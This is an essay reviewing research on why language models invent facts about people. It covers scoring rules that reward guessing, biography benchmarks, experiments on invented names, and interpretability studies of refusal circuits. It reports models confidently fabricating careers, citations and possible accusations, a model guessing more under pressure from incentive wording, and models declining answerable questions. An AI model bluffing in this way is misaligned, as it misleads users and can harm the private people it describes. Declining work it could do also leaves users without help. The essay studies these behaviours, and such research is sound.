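A chatbot could still learn to withhold its guesses, but Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* that training gives it little incentive to. He compares a language model to a pupil who has no idea who invented the cotton gin. Guessing Thomas Edison has perhaps a 10% chance of being right on any "who invented" question in American history, which is better than leaving a blank. A language model also lacks the embarrassment that would stop most pupils from bluffing through an entire essay.

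The penalty in text-prediction training depends on how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that puts 90% on the wrong surname is therefore penalized more than one that spreads its probability across several names. So Alexander's claim that training rewards a correct guess and doesn't punish an incorrect one is not quite right for text prediction. This training teaches a model to assign good probabilities. The problem arises when a program uses those probabilities to pick one word and the reader sees "Edison" without its probability.

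His description fits much better with the tests that developers use to compare finished models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). A guess with exactly a 75% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as declining to answer, and a guess with a lower chance loses points on average.

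Results that Kalai and colleagues give in OpenAI's summary of the paper show the effect of the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, though it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

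An earlier experiment shows that rewards can change what a model does when it lacks the answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on trivia and multiple-choice questions, giving it 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for declining, but increasingly declined them when there was no penalty for doing so.

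Kang and colleagues could also choose what the model guessed. In one version, the target answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, whatever the correct answers were. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between B and C. They call this a "blind guess", since it doesn't depend on the question. The drift was gradual, as one would expect if there is no sharp boundary between knowledge and guesswork. But it is an average over many questions, and an average can change gradually even if the change on each question is sudden.

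### A researcher known in his field

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, falls between Obama and Holmen in fame. He has published a lot, but few people outside his field have heard of him. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he asked a range of models for the "biography of Martin Monperrus", through developer interfaces rather than chat websites, and marked the answers himself. He points out that the subject of a biography can check private details that no database holds.

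His table has 33 rows, though the abstract gives the number of models as 29. Thirteen rows, including those for several versions of GPT-5 and Claude, show no errors. Others show as many as nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten.

Many of the errors were near misses:

- Monperrus finished his doctorate at Rennes 1 in 2008. Models gave 2007 or 2009, and the University of Lille or Bordeaux.
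- Grok 4 named Mireille Ducassé, another French computer scientist, as his supervisor instead of Jean-Marc Jézéquel.
- Models credited him with RepairThemAll, which his former students wrote without him, and with GenProg, a tool by other researchers in his field. One turned his program Astor into "AstOrGen".

Other details were less connected to his life, such as a postdoctoral position at McGill (he was at TU Darmstadt) and an interest in photography. But most of the errors would be plausible for a French software researcher of his generation, much as Copenhagen is for Karen Holm.

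The list does not show what caused each error. Monperrus later worked in Lille, so a model that placed his doctorate there may have misapplied a stored fact. Bordeaux looks more like a guess from his nationality and profession. If so, models make both kinds of error about a person with a moderate amount written about him, and the errors look alike in the output.

A test of one person with one prompt proves little. Each row records a single answer, and another run might have produced two errors instead of none. The error count also isn't adjusted for answer length. GPT-5-nano made no errors but wrote the shortest answer, while gpt-oss-20b wrote about eight times as much. Qwen3-235b replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true, but it tells the user nothing about him.

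### People absent from training

Outsiders can't check what a commercial model's training data contains about Monperrus. Researchers get around this by training small models on text about invented people, so they know exactly which people the training data covers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created 100,000 such people, each with a unique name and randomly chosen attributes such as birth date, university and employer.

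Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted this method to follow a small model through training. The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people came from each city. Its performance then plateaued for a while at about the best level possible for a model with no information about any individual. During this plateau, it was guessing purely from general frequencies. It learned where each person came from only afterwards.

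They also tested the model on 16,000 people it had never seen. A model making the best guess its knowledge allowed should have fallen back on the general frequencies for these people. The model did so during the plateau, but soon after it started to learn about individuals, it began to give wrong answers about unseen people with more confidence than the frequencies justified.

This is worse than an honest guess. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each a probability of 1% has an average loss of 6.6 bits, where loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A model that puts 50% on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 7.6 bits. Zucchet and colleagues found the same kind of excess loss on people absent from the training data.

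This counts against the simplest version of the single-cause account, because the model did worse on strangers than it could have done using the frequencies it had learned. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people from the training data influence these answers. If people with similar names do, a wrong answer about a stranger would come from stored information about somebody else. On average, the model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had seen, so its confidence gave some indication of what it didn't know.

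Models like these may exaggerate the problem, since their training contains no examples of admitting ignorance. They also can't reproduce the Karen Holm example, because a person's attributes are independent in their training data. No birthplace fits an architect better than any other, so a wrong answer can't become more believable as the model learns more about the person.

### A threshold or a gradient

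The two accounts differ most in what they predict about people better known than Brenda Johnston but less famous than Barack Obama. If associated and unassociated errors have different causes, a model should at some point in that range switch from filling a gap to retrieving facts, sometimes the wrong ones. If both are guesses, the amount of information the model has to guess from should only increase gradually.

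The refusal experiments of Cheang and colleagues don't clearly settle this. After refusal training on unassociated errors, LLaMA still answered most questions that led to associated ones. But it may have learned to decline whenever its confidence was low, and it would then keep making associated errors whatever their cause. A better test would compare the two kinds of error at equal levels of confidence.

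There is some evidence for a threshold. In experiments that mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that a model may fail to learn a fact at all if the fact appears too rarely or the model is too small. The threshold may differ between kinds of knowledge, so the change might look more gradual in real text, which mixes easy and difficult facts.

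Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. It answered correctly and confidently about the celebrities, and got about half of the answers right for everybody else. This average fits either account, because the model might have learned everything about half of the ordinary people or half of the facts about each of them.

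Scholarly references allow a closer look because each contains several facts about the same paper. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. Of its 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described real papers with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. When the paper was real, the model's reference was scored for similarity to the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores were about 0.2 higher for papers with ten times as many citations, and the improvement levelled off near 1,200 citations.

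GPT-4.1 became reliable on titles and first authors at lower citation counts than on journals and page numbers, and it never became reliable on publication years. Citations are only a rough measure of how often a paper appears in the training text, and the model had chosen which papers to recommend. Still, the pattern suggests a way to reconcile the evidence. Each fact may have its own threshold, so that a subject becomes known gradually as more of its facts cross theirs. A biography of somebody like Monperrus would then combine recalled details with guessed ones.

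The single-cause account must also cover errors about subjects for which the model has plenty of information. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 sometimes confused even highly cited papers when their titles and authors overlapped. This can be described as a guess from misleading evidence, like Chicago for Obama, but then knowledge doesn't only narrow the range of guesses. Some of what a model has stored about a subject also makes a particular wrong answer more likely, and more text about the subject could strengthen both the right answer and the wrong one.

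## The case that invented lives are the greater problem

Invented lives can be considered the greater problem for three reasons. Language models make far more errors about obscure people than about famous ones, an invented life can include a serious accusation, and readers usually know nothing about the person that would make them doubt the account.

### Biographies scored claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) devised a biography-scoring method that later researchers have often reused. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly from five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They measured fame by a person's mentions in Wikipedia or their page views, whichever was larger. This number ranged from under 100 in the lowest group to over 100,000 in the highest. They prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. A language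 model drafted a split of each biography into atomic claims, one set of annotators revised the draft, and another set checked the claims against English Wikipedia.

A biography's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote. A biography with 35 claims, about the average for ChatGPT, scores 20% if Wikipedia supports seven of them. Claims that build on an earlier unsupported one also count against the model. For example, one biography said Ylona Garcia appeared in a television series that Wikipedia does not connect with her, so the claim that it was a television series counted as unsupported even though it was true.

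ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, so about five in six of its claims about the latter lacked support. That is close to wholesale invention. PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, scored higher overall, at 71.5%, but its score also fell by about half as the people became less well known.

In every model, the later parts of a biography were less accurate than the earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies open with widely reported facts, such as nationality, and because early errors lead to further errors. The second reason would explain how a wrong profession in the first sentence can lead to an entire false career.

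An "unsupported" claim can still be true. The researchers searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare people and found that three were true. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. If the same share of everything counted against ChatGPT in the lowest group were true, its score there would rise from 16% to about 24%, which is still very low. The method can also be too generous. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) points out that it may approve a biography that combines true facts about several people who share a name.

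The scores also leave out requests that a model declined. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests, so the 16% covers only the biographies of obscure people that it wrote and doesn't measure how often a request produced one.

### Beyond Wikipedia

Mallen, Asai and colleagues found a similar pattern in short answers in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, such as which city somebody was born in or who directed a film. They ranked the subjects by popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo 6B answered 15% correctly, GPT-Neo 20B 16% and the GPT-3 model davinci-003 19%. Larger models did noticeably better than smaller ones only on subjects with more than about 10,000 views a month.

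Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Models did well on questions about countries even when the subject was little known, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that the models often used clues in the subject's name. The models may therefore have known even less about these subjects than their accuracy suggests.

Both tests drew their subjects from Wikipedia or Wikidata, as many newer ones do. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), for example, the least popular group of Chinese subjects consists of Wikipedia entries with fewer than 1,000 views a month. Most people have no entry, so even the least popular subjects in such a test are much better documented than Brenda Johnston.

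In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took names from WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots. After filtering, they had 7,917 names of people, places, products, programs and other things, 52% of which had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each one, then checked the claims against up to ten web pages per name.

A published comparison tested eight models on subjects with and without Wikipedia pages. All eight did worse on subjects without one, including two models that could search the web. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it had support, and declining to answer counted as a failure, so part of the drop could reflect models declining more often.

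People were also among the hardest subjects. For GPT-4o, 88% of claims about people were supported, compared with 92% of claims overall. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 59% and 75%. ChatGPT scored lower on FActScore, at 58%, but that test used different subjects, and many of the claims behind the higher scores were trivial, including one credited claim that the University of Cambridge is a university.

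The checking introduced errors too. Zhao and colleagues reviewed unsupported claims from three models by hand and found that 19% to 27% were not mistakes. Often, the web pages they had collected lacked the relevant information. Such gaps are probably more common for obscure subjects, which would exaggerate the difference. The researchers also removed names with several meanings and names for which they could collect no usable web page. These rules would exclude many private individuals, so even this test provides little evidence about them.

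### Festivals and battles that never happened

Newer evidence comes from names that refer to nothing. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, generated 62,411 of these, of which about 37,000 are technical terms and about 25,500 are names of events, creative works and places.

To make a term, their program joins parts of real words and substitutes the result into a real phrase. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". To make an event name, the program adds a distinctive word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". Jung and Gonen then searched a collection of web pages, books and papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded every name they found there. A few of the remaining names may refer to something real that isn't in the collection.

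They asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it arose or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of four human annotators well on a sample of 120 responses. Any response that wasn't an abstention counted as a hallucination, since an event that never happened has no date to give. The table shows how often models failed to abstain on a sample of 1,200 events, works and places.

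| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

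When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave another name for it.

The wording of the question strongly affected some models' answers. GPT-OSS rarely accepted a made-up name when asked directly whether the thing existed, but usually accepted it when the question assumed it existed. A request for a biography also assumes that the person exists, so this result is a bad sign for questions about obscure people.

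Model size was a poor guide to reliability. In the Qwen 3 family, the 14B version was generally the most reliable. The 32B version gave a location for 43% of the nonexistent events, works and places, compared with 16% for the 14B version. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rates in the table on every question except whether the thing existed, but it was also among the models that most often declined to answer questions about real and common things.

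Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information in 11 of them. In one, Mistral generated a statement that the Delta crash was not widely known, then a description of a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

These results matter for obscure people only if models treat rare things much as they treat nonexistent ones. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection and common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate for nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

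This gives limited support for using invented names as a stand-in for rare ones. A correlation can be strong even if a model abstains much more often about nonexistent things than about rare ones. The comparison also covers only whether models answer, which doesn't show that they invent, because an answer about a rare concept may be true.

Jung and Gonen left people out of their benchmark to protect privacy. A person's name may well be harder for a model to reject as invented, because "entermolecule chemistry" looks odd while almost any combination of a common first name and surname belongs to somebody. But chat training might have made models more careful about private individuals, and the benchmark can't show which effect is stronger. It also tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and Jung and Gonen note that the latest chatbots search the web before answering, which often leads them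 to abstain when they find nothing.

Some evidence from 2026 is more directly about people, but it is thin. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a language model's first-person account of a real woman's past with her records and found unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days described. However, the study covers only one woman, and asking for a memoir encourages a model to invent scenes in a way that asking who she is might not. Records also rarely cover everything someone did in a day.

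The scientist test by Hu and colleagues gives a weaker hint about newer models, which erred more often when the wrong option was the less famous of the two scientists, even though both had Wikipedia pages.

### Accusations without a record

Severity matters as well as frequency, because one false statement can do more damage than a hundred others. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a false murder conviction counts the same as a false birthplace. A wrong university in a celebrity's biography is usually a nuisance, but a false accusation about a private person, like the one in the Holmen complaint, could make them lose a job, a tenancy or a friendship.

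A famous person also has a public record that can contradict the accusation. If a chatbot claimed that Barack Obama had served a prison sentence, anybody could refute it using thousands of accounts of his life. A private person may have no such record. A lack of news coverage is evidence against a claim of a notorious murder, as in Holmen's case, but it is hardly evidence against a claim that somebody lost a job for stealing or settled a fraud case out of court, because newspapers seldom report such things.

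None of these benchmarks measures how often invented lives contain accusations, and the known cases became public because they were shocking. The typical invented life may well be dull, with an ordinary degree and job. Because the frequency of accusations is unknown, the case for worrying about them rests on how serious they are and how hard they are to disprove.

Among equally obscure people, some may also face a greater risk of a damaging guess than others. Mallen and colleagues expect language models to have less reliable knowledge of minority groups, and they cite earlier work showing that models often rely on stereotypes when uncertain. They infer, but did not test, that models will make more stereotyped guesses about members of those groups.

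Readers are also less likely to catch an invented life. Someone who asks about Obama already knows roughly who he is, and would reject a claim that he had worked as a dentist. But a reader who asks about Brenda Johnston may know only her name, which is also all the model has to work from, so any guess that fits the name will seem reasonable to that reader.

When Min and colleagues tested automatic fact-checkers, three accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. They did so even though one of the three could consult passages from Wikipedia, which describes him as a Canadian architect. A reader who knew nothing else about him could easily make the same mistake. The model's tone may not help the reader, because confident errors appear to be most common for less popular subjects.

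But the contrast between readers is easy to overstate, because people mostly ask about what they don't know, even when the subject is famous. A person who asks for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation can't recognise a wrong answer, however much they know about his career. Prior knowledge helps a reader catch a wholly invented life of a celebrity, but models seldom produce one. They do get single details wrong, and prior knowledge helps much less with those.

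### Errors per question and errors in use

The error rates above are all per question or per claim, in tests whose designers chose the mix of subjects. Min and colleagues deliberately sampled as many very rare people as very famous ones, but real users don't ask about the two groups equally. If they ask mostly about well-known people, a low error rate on those questions could still produce most of the errors people read.

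A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Divide all questions about people into those about well-known people, with an error rate of F, and those about obscure people, with an error rate of O. If s is the share of questions about obscure people, they account for most of the errors when

s × O > (1 − s) × F, or equivalently s > F / (F + O).

If every unsupported claim counts as an error, ChatGPT's 2023 scores imply that F was about 20% and O about 84%. The threshold is then 0.20 / 1.04, or about 19%. So if answers were equally long and at least a fifth of questions about people concerned obscure ones, most of the errors would be about obscure people. If the model declined half of the questions about obscure people, O would effectively fall to 42% and the threshold would rise to about 32%.

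As models improve, the threshold could rise or fall. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. If the error rate for famous people (F) fell to 5% while the rate for obscure people (O) stayed at 84%, questions about obscure people would cause most of the errors even if they made up only about 6% of the total.

The missing number is s, and no published data seem to supply it. Two sources come close but point in different directions.

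Mallen and colleagues say that the questions in Natural Questions, a widely used test made from real Google searches, are often about very popular subjects, which is partly why they built PopQA. They also warn that results from their generated questions may not carry over to facts that people come across naturally. Both points support the view that people ask mainly about the famous. But Natural Questions includes only searches for which Google returned a Wikipedia page near the top, which excluded most questions about private individuals. People may also ask a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine.

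The WildChat names suggest more interest in obscure subjects, since about half had no Wikipedia page, but Zhao and colleagues counted each name once, however many users had mentioned it. If 900 people asked about Taylor Swift and one asked about a local dentist, half of the names would lack a Wikipedia page, but only one question in 901 would be about someone without one. A name in a conversation also may not be the subject of a question, because users paste in letters and ask for help with essays. However, the filters removed many of the most obscure names, so the true share without a page could be higher than 52%.

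Even a good estimate of s would count every error equally. Most questions about celebrities are probably idle, but people who look up a private individual often have a practical reason, such as a job application or a first date. A wrong answer may affect a decision about that individual, who will probably never learn that anyone asked.

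## What happens when models learn to decline

Daniel Russell, a computer scientist from Google, asked two early chatbots for a 500-word biography of himself. ChatGPT-4 wrote one that was about 50% correct. When he asked again, requesting accuracy and citations, many details changed but the result was no better, and the works it cited often did not support its claims. Google's Bard replied that it did not have enough information about him. Russell found that Bard wrote biographies only of very well-known people, and its biography of the journalist Kara Swisher got several details wrong.

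One would expect this pattern if abstention removed wholesale inventions about obscure people but left errors about famous ones. But Russell tried only five biographies, all of which contained errors, and he judged the biographies from his own knowledge of the people. The test also dates from 2023 or early 2024, since Google renamed Bard in February 2024.

Russell called Bard's refusal "just wrong", because a Google search for his name and profession brought him up in the first 26 results. A language model may retain little from pages that a search engine can find, so Bard's reply may have described its own limits accurately. Either way, Bard gave the user no information, and neither did the one model that declined when Monperrus asked 29 models about himself.

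### A signal for unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside small open models for a signal that could cause refusals like Bard's. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

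They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they calculated

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

If 90% of known names and 10% of unknown names activated a direction, it would score 0.8. The researchers also looked for directions that unknown names activated more often than known ones. The best directions worked for all four kinds of name, and most of them were in the model's middle layers. LeBron James and *12 Angry Men* activated the known-name direction, while the invented player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men* activated the unknown-name direction.

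The labels are imperfect because a model can correctly guess two facts about someone it doesn't know, or miss the chosen facts about someone it does. As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, these songs activated the unknown-name directions more often and the known-name directions less often.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers used the chat version of Gemma, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They added a multiple of one direction to the vector for the name. The smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names when they added the unknown-name direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

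These additions were about twice as large as the vector itself, so they show the effect of exaggerating the direction. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, and refusals dropped sharply. They had found both directions in the version of Gemma without chat training, so chat training seems to have connected refusals to a signal the model already had.

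The unknown-name direction also made later attention heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known. Those heads carry out the third step of recall described by Geva and colleagues, extracting a fact from the subject's vector. A weak response to a name may therefore both block recall and prompt a refusal. This could explain why LLaMA learned to decline unassociated errors much more easily than associated ones.

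### Refusal as the starting point

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are directions much like those in Gemma, and worked out which features strengthen or weaken which others. When somebody asks Haiku about a person, the process runs roughly as follows:

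1. The format of a chat activates "can't answer" features, so Haiku starts out inclined to decline any question.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that inclination.
3. If Haiku has information about the person, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and Haiku answers.

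The researchers used Michael Batkin as an unknown name. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport he plays, without the chat format, Haiku added "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. When the researchers strengthened the features for known names and answers, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", but when they weakened the "known answer" features, it sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified".

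Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the equivalent change had made Gemma decline one about a famous basketball player. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

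If a familiar name is enough to suppress the refusal, a model may start to answer a question about a famous person without having the relevant fact. In Anthropic's example, Haiku was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

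Several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers weakened these features substantially, the refusal features grew stronger and Haiku eventually declined. The researchers suggest that Haiku began to answer because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it did not have the answer. The title it gave suits a deep learning researcher, so this is a profile-consistent error.

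It is less clear whether the wrong title was an associated error. Haiku may have had no title stored for Karpathy and guessed one from his field. It may also have confused two papers, since Karpathy co-authored a different paper with ImageNet in its title, a 2015 account of an image recognition contest. The interventions help explain why Haiku failed to decline, but they don't show where the title came from.

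Gemma could fail in the same way on names counted as known, because a name qualified once the model got two facts about it right, whatever else the model lacked. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for another signal in chat models that would separate right answers from wrong ones. In a small Gemma chat model, they found a direction that was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain things. Its strength just before the answer separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the model had some information about its own uncertainty even on questions it answered.

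### Knowing one thing about somebody

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested recognition with an open-ended prompt because a question about one fact would miss a model that could give only some other fact about the person. They gave 36 models a name with a short description, such as a job and a field, and asked for any information about the person. The prompt instructed models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. A model counted as recognising somebody if it gave at least one correct, specific fact that was not in the description.

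On average, 98% of the models recognised a recent Nobel laureate in physics, compared with 40% for a working researcher and 12% for a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models also tended to recognise an independent developer's software more often than they recognised the developer. A model could therefore recognise a programmer's name because of one popular tool but have no information about their education or birthplace.

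Li and Shi also asked models to compare pairs of names and report which they recognised better. The answers followed how prominent the names were in training text generally, which models from different companies have in common, rather than what the answering model had shown it knew. If name recognition inside the model works the same way, it will be least useful when the model lacks a particular fact about a famous person. But a model's report about itself may not match its internal signal. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction, and another language model judged the answers, so the details need independent confirmation.

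### Made-up names that models recognise

Name recognition can also fail when a model treats an unknown name as a known one. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three commercial models on 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. They paired each person with a made-up name that suited the same region and gender. For each name, they asked the model whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name, and told it not to guess. The model also had to choose the person's gender, age bracket, occupation and country from fixed lists, or answer "unknown".

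| Model | Famous people recognised | Made-up names recognised | Occupation correct, if recognised | Country correct, if recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% | 91.3% | 87.2% |

When the models recognised a famous person, they chose the right gender more than 99.9% of the time and the right age bracket at least 97% of the time. They had only five age brackets to choose from, though, which is much easier than giving a date of birth. The scores for country were lower, partly because many celebrities were born in one country and live in another. These results show that the models had basic information about nearly everybody they recognised, but the tests didn't cover details such as a dissertation title.

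Gemini claimed to recognise about one made-up name in five, and GPT-5.6 Luna about one in seven. The true rate of false recognition is probably lower than the table suggests, because some of these claims may have been right. Wang and Song excluded names that belong to somebody with a substantial Wikidata entry, but a common first name and surname will often belong to a minor footballer or local politician.

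All three models received the same names, so chance matches cannot easily explain the differences between them. Claude claimed to recognise only about a quarter as many made-up names as Gemini, but it also failed to recognise 7.3% of the celebrities, compared with 1.2% for Gemini. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates the ability to tell two groups apart from the readiness to say yes. If z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, then

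d′ = z(famous people recognised) − z(made-up names recognised).

This gives about 3.1 for Claude and Gemini and 3.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, the three models were about equally good at telling famous names from made-up ones, but Claude required a stronger signal before it answered yes. A stricter cut-off prevents some inventions but also produces more refusals like the one Russell received.

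The wording of Wang and Song's test should have made abstention easy. Jung and Gonen found that some models accept far more invented names when a question assumes that the thing exists, as a request for a biography does. Wang and Song did not ask for biographies, so their test does not show whether a model that claims to recognise a name would also invent details of that person's life.

### A famous name in an unrelated text

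A second experiment by Wang and Song suggests that a familiar name can also make a current model less likely to abstain. They gave the models short texts about ordinary activities, such as one in which Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket and country using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text did not give enough information, which was the right answer for all three labels.

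Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave it. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the person with the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases, but never when the text used a made-up name. Nearly all of its unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, but they would be false if the text were about somebody else called Sheryl Crow.

Incentives made the problem worse. The rate rose to about 26% when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and to about 29% when it offered a bonus for specific labels. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure reduced the rate to zero. So the model could abstain about familiar names, but it did not always do so without the reminder.

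As in the Karpathy example, a familiar name led the model to answer when it should have abstained. But GPT-5.6 Luna had the celebrity's occupation, so its mistake was using that information at all. Nobody traced what happened inside the model, and two of the three models did not make the mistake.

### How often newer models decline

Some newer models decline far more often than their predecessors when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, measures this with a general knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is

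wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals).

According to the newsletter karozieminski, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. Of the 43 questions in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, it would therefore get about 37 wrong and decline about 6. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it gave at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

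A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because one that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, at 65%. Some evaluations account for both accuracy and hallucinations by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a set of hard factual questions scored this way, so a wrong guess loses a point and admitting uncertainty does not change the score.

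*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that even the most advanced models still struggle to judge when to decline, and that models that decline more often can also decline more questions they could have answered. The AA-Omniscience rates cover many subjects besides people and don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones. Gemini's 4% therefore shows that a model can make few errors overall, but not whether the remaining ones are errors about famous subjects or inventions about obscure ones.

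### Which errors remain

As the earlier calculation showed, the refusal rates that Cheang and colleagues measured for LLaMA would cut associated errors from 14 to about 10 per 100 questions about the most popular people, and unassociated errors from 34 to about 6. The associated share of errors would rise from 29% to about 62%. But the refusal rates come from a separate test set, which mixed people of all levels of popularity.

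The difference matters because a model probably declines less readily when it recognises the name. Many unassociated errors about popular people may be like Haiku's about Karpathy, where a familiar name suppresses the refusal even though the model lacks the fact. If LLaMA declined only half of the unassociated errors about popular people, 17 would remain alongside the 10 associated ones, and the associated share would be about 37%. Associated errors become the majority only if the model declines more than about 70% of the unassociated ones. Most of the remaining errors about famous people could therefore still be guesses at facts the model lacks.

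Declining at the measured rates would not eliminate inventions about obscure people either. The table applies these rates to the most and least popular groups and includes the correct answers that LLaMA would withhold.

| Per 100 questions | Most popular group | Least popular group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before training | 48 | 95 |
| Errors after training | 16 | 18 |
| Correct answers after training | 37 | 4 |
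| Share of remaining answers that are wrong | 31% | 83% |

Before a model learns to decline, it makes twice as many errors about obscure people as about popular people when asked equal numbers of questions about each group. Afterward, it makes only slightly more. But most of the few answers it still gives about obscure people are wrong, so an answer is a poor sign that the model has any information about them.

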